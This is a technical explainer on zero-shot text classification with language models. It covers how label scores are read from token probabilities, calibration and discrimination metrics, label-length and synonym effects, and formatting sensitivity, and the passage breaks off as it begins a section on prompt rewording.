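# Using language models as zero-shot classifiers: prompt sensitivity, label bias and probability estimates

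## What is a zero-shot classifier, and what would make its score a probability?

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as email into "spam" and "not spam", customers' messages into the departments that should answer them, or news articles into subjects. To build a classifier, people traditionally label a large sample of texts by hand and fit a statistical model to it. With a large language model, which is a program trained to predict how a text continues, the user can instead write a prompt that names the categories and includes the text, then take the category from the model's output. A language model that assigns categories from a prompt alone, with no labelled examples of the task, is a zero-shot classifier.

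A zero-shot classifier can return a number along with each label, such as 0.9 for "spam". A mail filter might delete every message that scores above 0.95, a moderation team might review by hand anything below 0.8, and a researcher might add up the scores to estimate how common a category is. These uses all treat the score as a probability, and whether that is justified depends on how the classifier produces it.

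### From a message to a label

Suppose the message is "You have won a free cruise, reply today". A template, the fixed part of the prompt, surrounds it: first the word "Message", then the text, then "Is this message spam? Answer Yes or No. Answer:". "Yes" and "No" are the label words, which stand for the two categories in the model's output. ("Spam" and "not spam" would also do, but they differ in length, and comparing label words of different lengths takes extra rules.)

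The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which for an older model such as GPT-3 means about 50,000 of them. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns the logits into token probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

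p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 7.2 and "No" a logit of 5.0, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.54 and 0.06. The remaining 0.40 is spread over other tokens, such as "This", "Spam" or "yes" without a capital. The readout is the rule that turns the output into one score per category. The usual readout ignores the 0.40 and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, so "spam" scores 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9 and "not spam" scores 0.1. The label is the category with the higher score.

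Rescaling this way gives the same result as a softmax over the two label words alone, because the large sum in the denominator cancels. The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two logits. Here the difference is 2.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) is 0.9. The score does not reflect the label mass, which is the total probability the model gave the two label words. If "Yes" had probability 0.0009 and "No" had 0.0001, the classifier would still return 0.9, even though the model put 99.9% of its probability on continuations that answer neither way.

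### Zero-shot, few-shot and trained classifiers

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and most of the vocabulary used today. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, before the text to classify. In zero-shot prompting, it contains only an instruction and the text. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing training on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands or more. Brown and colleagues warned in a footnote that "zero-shot" was already ambiguous, since some people used it for any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even when the prompt contained examples.

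Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, had defined the term more strictly, requiring that no labelled data for the categories in question be used at any point in developing the classifier. They also pointed out that category names matter more without labelled data. A conventional classifier converts its categories into index numbers, so renaming "sports" to "category 3" makes no difference, but for a zero-shot classifier the name provides most of the category's definition.

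Labelled data also supply the base rate, the true share of each category. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, point out that a trained classifier starts with the category frequencies of its training set, whereas a zero-shot model has no such starting point for the task.

### A short history

Zero-shot classification predates large language models. Yin and colleagues trace it to "dataless classification", a 2008 method that compared a text with the name of a category by relating both to Wikipedia articles. They proposed recasting classification as textual entailment, the question of whether one sentence follows from another. The text is the premise, and the category is turned into a hypothesis such as "this text is about sports". They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on existing entailment datasets and applied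 it to categories it had not been trained on. On ten topics from Yahoo's question forum, their combined model reached 45.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for always choosing the same topic. This early approach was already sensitive to wording. Replacing the category names in the hypotheses with dictionary definitions lowered topic accuracy from 48.4% to 26.0%.

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) used fill-in-the-blank prompts to classify text. To predict a restaurant review's star rating, it appended "All in all, it was ___" and compared the model's scores for "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". The softmax over label words alone, in the form given above, also comes from this paper, which calls the template a pattern and the mapping to label words a verbalizer. Without any training, prompts of this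 kind averaged 69.5% accuracy on a four-way news task. A standard classifier managed 25%, which is chance, when trained on ten labelled articles, and 82.1% when trained on fifty. On all four English datasets tested, the untrained prompts did better than a classifier trained on ten examples but worse than one trained on fifty.

GPT-3 removed the need for a blank. The model continues the prompt, and the experimenter compares how likely each permitted answer is. Brown and colleagues gave the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. Instruction tuning came next. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task they had held back. It beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. Chat models descend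 from this approach. The newest kind of zero-shot classifier is the decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option and writes no text. The best known, TypeSafe AI's Jev, came out in September 2026.

To compare these families one needs a measure that does not let a common category drown out a rare one. Precision is the share of texts given a label that truly belong to the category, recall is the share of the category's texts that received the label, and F1 combines them:

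F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) measured it for 38 models on 22 English datasets. The best entailment model reached 0.60 and the best prompted language model 0.67. The highest score, 0.72, went to a reranker, a model built to order search results by relevance. Aarab tested no model above 12 billion parameters, so 0.67 is a lower bound on what prompted models can reach. It is also hard to be sure that any such test is zero-shot, because a model's training text may include public datasets.

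### Against small trained classifiers

A model a thousandth the size of a frontier chatbot can still be the better classifier if it has been trained on labelled data. The usual reference for this is Bucher and Martini (2024), *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. GPT-4 came close at classifying the tone of economic news, with 87% accuracy against 92% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On whether tweets supported a Supreme Court nominee, the best prompted model reached 61%, against 94% for the best trained one. Bucher and Martini found that 200 to 500 labels were usually enough. One of their four comparisons looks unreliable. The prompted chatbots detected anger in German political texts with 15% to 20% accuracy, but a yes-or-no classifier that is right 15% of the time would be right 85% of the time with its answers swapped. This suggests a mismatch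 in how the answers were coded more than an inability to recognise anger.

More recent evidence has narrowed the gap on some tasks and left it wide on others. Iqbal and colleagues asked how many labels a fine-tuned DeBERTa, another small language model, needs before it clearly overtakes Jev:

| Task | Categories | Jev, macro F1 | DeBERTa on all training data, macro F1 | Labels needed to overtake Jev |
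|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | not reached with 14,939 |

In the two assistant tasks, each text came with a shortlist of 18 to 22 options that always included the right one, so these tasks are easier than they sound. The label counts also slightly understate how much labelled data the trained model needs, because the experimenters chose its settings on a full-sized development set at every budget. Even so, the amount of labelling needed to beat the zero-shot model varies widely, from a few afternoons' work on hate speech to possibly more than fifteen thousand labels on the general assistant.

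The number of categories may be part of the explanation, since each needs its own examples. But the other recent comparisons suggest that it also matters whether a category means what its name ordinarily means. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a trained model on sentiment, while the trained model beat most of them on genre and topic, where the labels follow written guidelines. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) tests whether models can identify the editorial desk to which French newspapers assign an article. A small trained model reached an accuracy of 0.799, compared with 0.753 to 0.778 for three large prompted models, and adding examples to the prompt did not help. Newspapers assign stories to desks by house convention, which a prompt of a few lines doesn't convey. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the best commercial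 model scored 65.9% on a sample of 2,000 recorded terrorist attacks, while the weakest fine-tuned model scored 72.9%. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar order for Reddit replies to misinformation, with the largest gap on replies that express belief in the false claim.

There are exceptions in both directions, and *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature on which approach works best when, partly because many reported differences are within the margin of error. The usual reason to use a zero-shot classifier is convenience rather than accuracy, since it needs no labelling and its categories can be changed in a minute. But without labelled data, there is no direct way to check what a score of 0.9 means.

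### What a class probability claims

A single message either is spam or is not. To say that its probability of being spam is 0.9 is to say something about a group: of all the messages in some collection that receive this score, nine in ten are spam. For a score to be a probability in this sense, the statement has to hold at every value s that the classifier returns:

P(spam | score = s) = s

The softmax output instead estimates how often "Yes" would follow this prompt in text like the model's training data. This would match the probability that the message is spam if the people who wrote such text answered truthfully, if "Yes" made up the same share of affirmative answers as "No" did of negative ones, and if spam were as common in those exchanges as in the user's inbox. Reading out the token probabilities doesn't ensure that any of these conditions hold. Later training for helpful conversation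 also changes the token probabilities, for reasons unrelated to spam.

The right score also depends on how common spam is. Suppose a certain kind of message is nine times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail. In an inbox that is half spam, nine in ten such messages are spam, so the right score is 0.9. In an inbox where one message in ten is spam, the odds of spam start at 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies them by 9, which makes them even, so the right score is 0.5. Given the same prompt, a zero-shot classifier will return the same score for both inboxes, and that score cannot be correct for both.

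### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies just described. Researchers usually check a weaker version that looks only at confidence, the score of the category the model chose. In this version, about 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. This check can miss errors that cancel out. For example, a model might answer "spam" 100 times with confidence 0.9 and be right 80 times, then answer "not spam" 100 times with the same confidence and be right every time. It passes the check because 180 of its 200 answers are right, which is exactly 90%. But anyone who deletes the messages scored 0.9 for spam will lose 20 legitimate ones, twice as many as the score implies.

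Discrimination is how well the scores separate one group from another, regardless of their numerical values. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a spam classifier, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen spam message has a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with a tie counting as half.

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

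A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves AUROC untouched while it ruins the calibration. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give an example of good sorting with bad probabilities. Under one of their prompts GPT-3 gave too high a score for "Positive" to nearly everything, so the natural cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have classified 94% of the texts correctly. (The "calibration" in their title means correcting a model's lean towards certain labels, a use they themselves set apart from the statistical one.)

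A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for sorting mail. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are spam, and a classifier gives every message a spam score of 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated because 20% of the messages are spam, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of messages is tied. A second classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 200 messages, of which 160 are spam, and 0.05 to the other 800, of which 40 are spam. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.875.

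Papers on confidence often compute AUROC for a different pair of groups, right answers and wrong answers. Computed this way from the same scores, the second classifier's AUROC is only 0.66, so the two kinds of AUROC should never appear in the same column. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) uses the right-against-wrong version. It found that confidence stated in words by Google's Gemma 4 31B was better calibrated than confidence from the model's token probabilities, but discriminated less well between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.673 against 0.775).

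### ECE, the Brier score and why papers report both

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on miscalibration. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score p(i) and the outcome y(i), which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

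Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

Lower values are better for both the ECE and the Brier score. If a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the confidence had been 0.7 instead, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score would be (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Iqbal and colleagues found similar overconfidence on hate speech, where only 67.4% of the answers to which Jev gave a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

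The improvement from 0.25 to 0.21 is 0.04, the square of the gap between the score and the share of right answers. In general, if a share r of the answers in a group is right and every answer has the score s, the Brier score is (s − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term is smallest when s equals r, so reporting the true frequency gives the best Brier score. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The second term is the uncertainty left inside the group, and a classifier can lower it only by splitting the group into likelier and less likely cases. This is why the two spam classifiers have different Brier scores even though both have an ECE of zero. The one that gives every message the base rate scores 0.16, and the one that separates likely spam from the rest scores 0.07.

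Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. Suppose ten answers each have a confidence of 0.62 and eight are right, while another ten each have a confidence of 0.78 and six are right. With five equal bins, all twenty fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. With fifteen bins, a common choice, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.18, so the ECE is 0.18. But narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can produce gaps. Even if answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time in the long run, the accuracy of a group of ten will differ from 0.7 by 0.11 on average, and these differences don't cancel because ECE adds up absolute values. Iqbal and colleagues report Brier scores beside ECE for this reason, having seen ECE rise by up to 1.4 percentage points just from redrawing their test texts at random.

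The other proper scoring rule in common use is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the true category. It penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimals and gave the true category a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of the texts, depending on the dataset. The analyst has to replace those zeros with a tiny positive number, and Jev's log loss then depends mainly on which number they choose. The Brier score avoids this problem but needs a baseline for comparison. Where 1% of messages are spam, giving every message a score of 0.01 earns a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the scores don't distinguish spam from other messages.

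## How are category scores read from token probabilities?

Scores are simple to read in the spam example because each label word is a single token, but most category names are longer. "Sports" may be one token while "science and technology" is three. There are several reasonable ways to compare names of different lengths, and they can give the same text different scores and sometimes different labels.

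### One token per category

One way around long names is to list the categories in the prompt as "A. sports" and "B. science and technology" and ask for the letter. Numbers also work. The scores are then read as in the spam example, with letters in place of "Yes" and "No". This takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt), however many categories there are. But the model now has to match the text to a category and the category to its letter, and Cook and Song found that such stand-ins lowered accuracy by three to six points on average. Models also tend to favour particular letters whatever the text.

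### Scoring the whole name

To score the name itself, one appends it to the prompt and reads off the probability of each of its tokens, given everything before it. The probability of the whole name is the product of these, or equivalently, its logarithm is the sum of theirs. For a label y with tokens t(1) to t(n):

S(y) = Σ log p(t(i) | prompt, t(1), …, t(i−1))

score(y) = exp(S(y)) / Σ exp(S(y′))

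The second sum runs over all the categories y′. Suppose a model is classifying a news story about running shoes with built-in sensors. The name "sports" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, and "science and technology" is three tokens with a total log-probability of −1.7. The probabilities are 0.30 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.62 for sports and 0.38 for science. The 0.62 is the model's probability of writing "sports", given that it writes one of the two names.

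This rule puts longer names at a disadvantage because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Length normalisation replaces S(y) with S(y)/n, the average log-probability per token. "Science and technology" then scores −1.7/3 = −0.57 against −1.2 for "sports", and the softmax gives science 0.65. The predicted label changes from sports to science, even though the model, prompt and story are the same.

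Dividing by length can easily overcorrect. After "science and", the word "technology" is close to certain and costs the label almost nothing, yet it counts as a full token in the denominator. Cook and Song also tried a milder penalty that Google's researchers had designed for machine translation:

S(y) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6

For three tokens the divisor is 1.19 instead of 3, and sports again ranks first, with 0.56. Whichever divisor is used, the score is no longer the probability of any text the model might write. Favoring short or long names is itself a kind of label bias.

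One label can also be the beginning of another, as "sports" is of "sports betting". The shorter label can then never have a lower summed score than the longer one, because every answer that reads "sports betting" also begins with "sports". Cook and Song therefore include the probability that the answer ends after the label. They pool all the tokens that could end it, such as the marker that closes the model's turn or, if the answer is in JSON (a text format that programs can parse), the closing quotation mark.

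Scoring whole names takes one pass per category, because a single pass over the prompt and a name yields the probabilities of all the tokens in that name. 150 categories therefore need 150 passes, but software can process the shared prompt once, store the computations, and then process only the few tokens of each name.

### Prefix trees

Many label sets repeat themselves. One of Cook and Song's datasets sorts film reviews into "very negative", "negative", "neutral", "positive" and "very positive", and two of these names start with the same word. A prefix tree stores such labels so that they share a path until they diverge. At each step the readout looks only at the tokens that continue some label, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and multiplies the results along the path:

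score(y) = Π [ p(t(i) | prompt, t(1), …, t(i−1)) / Σ p(c | prompt, t(1), …, t(i−1)) ]

Here c runs over the permitted tokens at that step. If only one token is permitted, its probability is 1, so it doesn't affect the label's score. In the news example, only the first token has an alternative. Suppose the log-probabilities of "science", "and" and "technology" are −1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The tree uses only the −1.1 and the −1.2 of "sports", which gives "science and technology" a probability of 0.52.

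Cook and Song propose a related rule, decision-only scoring. It uses the summed log-probability from before, but adds up only the tokens where labels diverge:

S_D(y) = Σ log p(t(i) | prompt, t(1), …, t(i−1)), for i in D(y)

D(y) is the set of positions at which the label had a rival. One can also divide by the number of such positions, which avoids giving credit for predictable tokens like "technology". Both the tree and decision-only scoring need a pass only where the labels branch, and K labels can have at most K − 1 branching points. Compared with working through every token, Cook and Song saved 96% of the decoding steps on 77 kinds of banking request, 92% on 151 kinds of request to an assistant and 88% on 20 newsgroups. (The saving in time is smaller because of overheads.)

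| Readout | Sports | Science and technology | Passes for K categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.62 | 0.38 | K |
| Google's length penalty | 0.56 | 0.44 | K |
| Length-normalised | 0.35 | 0.65 | K |
| Prefix tree | 0.48 | 0.52 | one per branching point |
| Decision-only, summed | 0.48 | 0.52 | one per branching point |

The last two rules agree here because there is only one branching point, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose that, for a film review, the model gives "very" a probability of 0.30, "positive" 0.20, and almost nothing to "neutral" and "negative". After "very", it gives "positive" 0.5 and "negative" 0.1, and the other 0.4 goes to words such as "good". The summed scores are 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "very positive", 0.03 for "very negative" and 0.20 for "positive", so "positive" ranks first with 0.53 after rescaling. The tree rescales at the first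 step, where "very" gets 0.6, and again at the second, where "positive" gets 0.5/0.6. "Very positive" therefore ranks first with 0.50, ahead of "positive" with 0.40.

The difference comes from the 0.4 that went to "good" and similar words. The summed rule discards this probability, while the tree divides it between the two labels that begin with "very". That seems right for "very good", but it would be wrong for a story that made the model favour "science fiction", because the tree would add that probability to "science and technology".

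Constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a prescribed form, makes the same step-by-step adjustment. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the others and picks one. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Parser Already Knows* how far this can distort the model's own probabilities. Their toy model writes five binary digits at random, and the permitted outputs are 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. All seventeen are equally likely, so each should come up one time in seventeen. But step-by-step masking picks 0 as the first digit half the time, after which only 00000 is possible, so that string gets a probability of 1/2. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to correct such distortions, because nobody can list every valid query in a database language and add up the probabilities. A classifier's categories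 can be listed, so the summed rule gives the undistorted probabilities directly.

### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True), a method that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns any classification into a yes-or-no question. The model first chooses a category. A second prompt then shows it the text and the chosen category and asks whether the answer is true:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

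This method takes one pass on top of those that produced the answer. The length of the category's name no longer affects the score, and the method works even if the first answer was free text. But it scores only the chosen category. Scoring all K categories takes K separate questions, and the K scores need not add up to 1. The second question is also a zero-shot classification, with "True" and "False" as label words, so a bias towards "True" will inflate every score.

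### What renormalising hides

Like the readout in the spam example, all of these ignore the label mass. Suppose "spam" has a probability of 0.03 and "ham" (an old name for legitimate mail) has 0.01. The label mass is only 0.04, but the classifier reports 0.75 for spam. Some of the other 0.96 may be on "Spam" with a capital or on "junk", which would support the spam label, or on "I" as the start of a refusal.

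Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, use the label mass to work out when the discarded probability could have changed the label. It cannot have done so if

1 − label mass < p(best label) − p(second-best label)

In their example, the question is where a person could submerge themselves in water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so "whirlpool bath" would still have the higher probability even if all of the remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle". Depending on where the 0.10 belongs, the share for "whirlpool bath" is between 0.55 and 0.65, so the renormalised score of 0.61 is a fair summary. For the spam message, the share could be anything from 0.03 to 0.99.

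The easiest way to raise label mass is to put the options in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, the models put almost no probability on the listed answers when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options. Including only the options raised the average label mass to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points but improved accuracy by 12 points. So the options mostly affect whether the model uses the listed words, and the question helps it choose among them.

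High label mass therefore does not guarantee a good answer. Two of the older models, OPT 30B and GPT-3's "curie", were most accurate with the prompts that gave them the lowest label mass. Neither was instruction-tuned, and a question without answer options was probably closest to their training text. For the strongest instruction-tuned models, showing the options was essential. Low label mass is still a useful warning, and it is easy to store beside each score.

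### Competition between synonyms

The bath question comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). Its options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", but the prompt doesn't list them. Even if the model favours a bath as the answer, "bathtub" is a much more common term, and any probability that goes to "bathtub" is lost to "whirlpool bath". "Puddle" has fewer synonyms competing with it and can get the highest score for that reason alone. Holtzman and colleagues call this effect surface form competition.

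Their remedy is to ask how much the text raises the probability of each label, compared with a prompt that contains no text:

PMI(y) = log p(y | prompt with text) − log p(y | prompt without text)

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The prompt without text is a short neutral string, usually just the end of the template, so that the model still predicts an answer of the right kind. In the news example, suppose "sports" has a log-probability of −1.0 after "Topic:" alone, and "science and technology" has −3.0. Adding the story lowers the first by 0.2 and raises the second by 1.3, so "science and technology" wins, with 0.82 after a softmax. The method adds little computation if the categories are fixed, because the log-probabilities without the text are the same for every story and need computing only once.

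For the largest GPT-3 model, PMI gave the best or joint-best accuracy on ten of sixteen test sets. Accuracy rose from 47.2% to 58.4% at sorting questions by type, and from 63.6% to 71.4% at separating positive from negative film reviews. On news topics PMI made no real difference (75.4% against 74.7%). It did badly where the wording of the options helps identify the right answer. HellaSwag asks which of several endings fits a passage, and many of the wrong endings are odd sentences on their own. Dividing by each ending's standalone probability removes that clue, and accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens scored 77.2%.

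It is less certain that competition between synonyms explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect. Instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3am" as continuations of "the bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" as a continuation of each explanation. Both options are then scored on the same string, so neither loses probability to its own synonyms. They conclude that competition is the main reason raw scoring falls short of PMI. But in their table, raw scoring does better on the reversed questions than on the originals for only four of the eight models, and it does slightly worse for the largest (83.6% against 85.2%). Some of PMI's benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from correcting for how common each answer is.

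Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI consistently helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but generally made the strongest instruction-tuned models less accurate when it did. They also point out that choosing the label with the highest PMI is the same as choosing the label under which the text is most probable, so a category that fits many different texts spreads its probability among them and scores lower on each. Since most people now use instruction-tuned models and name the categories in the prompt, PMI is no longer a sensible default.

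### Pooling the words near each label

A proposal from 2026 tries to recover the synonyms' probability instead of dividing it out. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, take the 50 likeliest next tokens and give each a weight for every label, based on how similar the two are in the model's output embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model):

w(v, y) = max(0, similarity(v, y) − 0.8)

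score(y) = Σ p(v) × w(v, y) / Σ Σ p(v) × w(v, y′)

The sums run over the tokens v, and the sum in the denominator also runs over all the labels y′. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is 1 for identical tokens. A similarity of 0.8 or below adds nothing to the sums.

The tests used two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, on Reddit comments labelled from a set of 28 emotions and on online comments whose toxicity people had disagreed about. For Qwen on the emotions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.574 to 0.069 and macro F1 rose from 0.229 to 0.267. For Phi on the toxic comments, ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.092 and AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.835. The score for one comment fell from 0.91 to 0.66, closer to the average toxicity of 0.60 that human raters had given it.

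The large drop in ECE is weak evidence that synonyms were the problem. These models were so overconfident that almost anything that pulled the scores towards the middle would have lowered ECE, and the only comparison is with the ordinary readout. The modest gains in F1 and AUROC are better evidence that pooling adds information. The formula still renormalises over the labels. If, in the spam example, "junk" has a probability of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.9 to "spam", the pooled score for spam is (0.03 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.1) / (0.03 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.2) = 0.89. Pooling has made the classifier more confident, even though the calculation still leaves out 86% of the probability. Pooling softens scores only when some of the pooled tokens resemble a rival label.

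The method requires single-token labels and access to the model's embeddings, and Badhe and colleagues tested it only in English. It is also sensitive to the threshold, and finding the best value requires labelled data. With 50 tokens, ECE was 0.115 at a threshold of 0.80, but 0.150 at 0.75 and 0.184 at 0.85.

### When the first token is not the answer

A chat model may open with "Sure" or "I think" before it gives the category. The first-token readout then compares the probabilities of letters that the model would not have written at that position, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer that follows. To measure how often this matters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the most likely option letter at the first position with the model's full written reply.

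On survey questions about public issues, the first token and the written answer of Llama2-7b-Chat disagreed 66.2% of the time. Many of its replies were refusals, which a readout restricted to the answer options cannot detect. On MMLU, where refusals were rarer, the two disagreed on 51.4% of the questions, and the model's accuracy was 34.9% by the first-token readout and 41.0% by the written answers. Mismatches were less common in larger Llama models, and they occurred on 9% to 15% of the MMLU questions in the Mistral models. Stricter instructions, such as to start with a single letter, usually reduced the mismatch, but showing an example of the format could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token readout for the largest Llama model was C about 85% of the time, though its written answers were spread more evenly.

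*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that written answers were also more robust than answers read from token probabilities when the questions were perturbed. The two methods were similarly robust for only one of the models tested, the one where they agreed.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler failure, in which the first token is a valid letter but not the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". They begin the model's reply with a fixed phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that a letter is the natural next token. This raised average accuracy over 14 test sets for all eight models they tried, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. The largest gain was for Gemma-2-9B, whose first-token accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9%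 to 72.1%. The model could evidently already answer many of those questions, but its first token without the added phrase didn't show this. Simply asking for the letter in the prompt raised its accuracy to 70.2%, but that worked less reliably for other models.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the problem has since shrunk. Cook and Song compared free answers with answers restricted to the label set, using the full names as labels. For Gemma 4 31B, the restriction changed whether the answer was right on at most 0.05% of the texts in any of five datasets. Very small models remain unreliable. With Llama 3.2 1B on the banking requests, the restriction changed 11.6% of the answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right.

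### The space before the letter

Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the next token should include the space. If it ends in "Answer: ", the prompt already contains the space, so the next token should be the letter alone. Researchers have used both conventions, generally without comment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares them on 15 models and finds that every model was more accurate on MMLU when the space was part of the letter's token. Most of the gains were below two points, but they were enough to move Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11 points. Calibration usually improved too, and for Gemma 3 4B the ECE on MMLU fell from 0.074 to 0.017. A template should therefore normally end without a trailing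 space, and scores should be read from the letter tokens that include the space.

This effect didn't occur with numbers in the Llama 3.1 model tested, because its tokenizer always splits the space from the digit, so both conventions lead to the same final token. A leading space can still affect numeric answers, however. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) restricted models to digits written with or without a leading space. Llama 3.1 8B chose a different number in each case when asked to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, though the two sets of options look identical on screen. Across four tasks and eight models, allowing for the leading space improved results by 5% to 10%, but made no difference for Phi 3.

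### Forcing the output into a format

People often ask for the label in JSON so that another program can read it. The request itself may interfere with the classification, and constrained decoding, which enforces the format, may then force tokens the model would not have chosen. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which of these does more harm. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that structured output lowered accuracy for most combinations of open-weight model, task and format, whether or not the software enforced the format. Recent closed models seemed to have overcome the problem, and letting a model reason freely before it filled in the structure recovered most of the loss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. That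 comparison covers only three models, so the papers may disagree because they tested different ones.

Enforcing JSON output seems to reduce average classification accuracy only slightly. Excluding the two weakest models, Cook and Song measured a mean accuracy of 72.3% when models wrote JSON freely and 71.5% when the software enforced it. Individual labels changed more than the average did. For Qwen3 14B on the film reviews, enforcing JSON corrected 7.5% of the labels and made 8.9% wrong, so about one review in six changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

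## How much do the labels change when the prompt is reworded?

Rewording a prompt, like forcing JSON output, can change many individual labels while barely changing average accuracy, though sometimes the average changes too. Measuring the effect requires first separating the rewordings that should change the labels from those that shouldn't.

### Format, wording and definition

The spam template can change in three ways. A formatting change keeps the same words but might write "MESSAGE" for "Message" or replace a space with a line break. A paraphrase replaces "Is this message spam?" with "Would you call this message spam?" A change of definition adds a sentence such as "Count newsletters the reader signed up for as spam". This alters the task, so some labels should change. Prompt sensitivity covers only formatting changes and paraphrases, which leave the task the same and so shouldn't change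 the labels.

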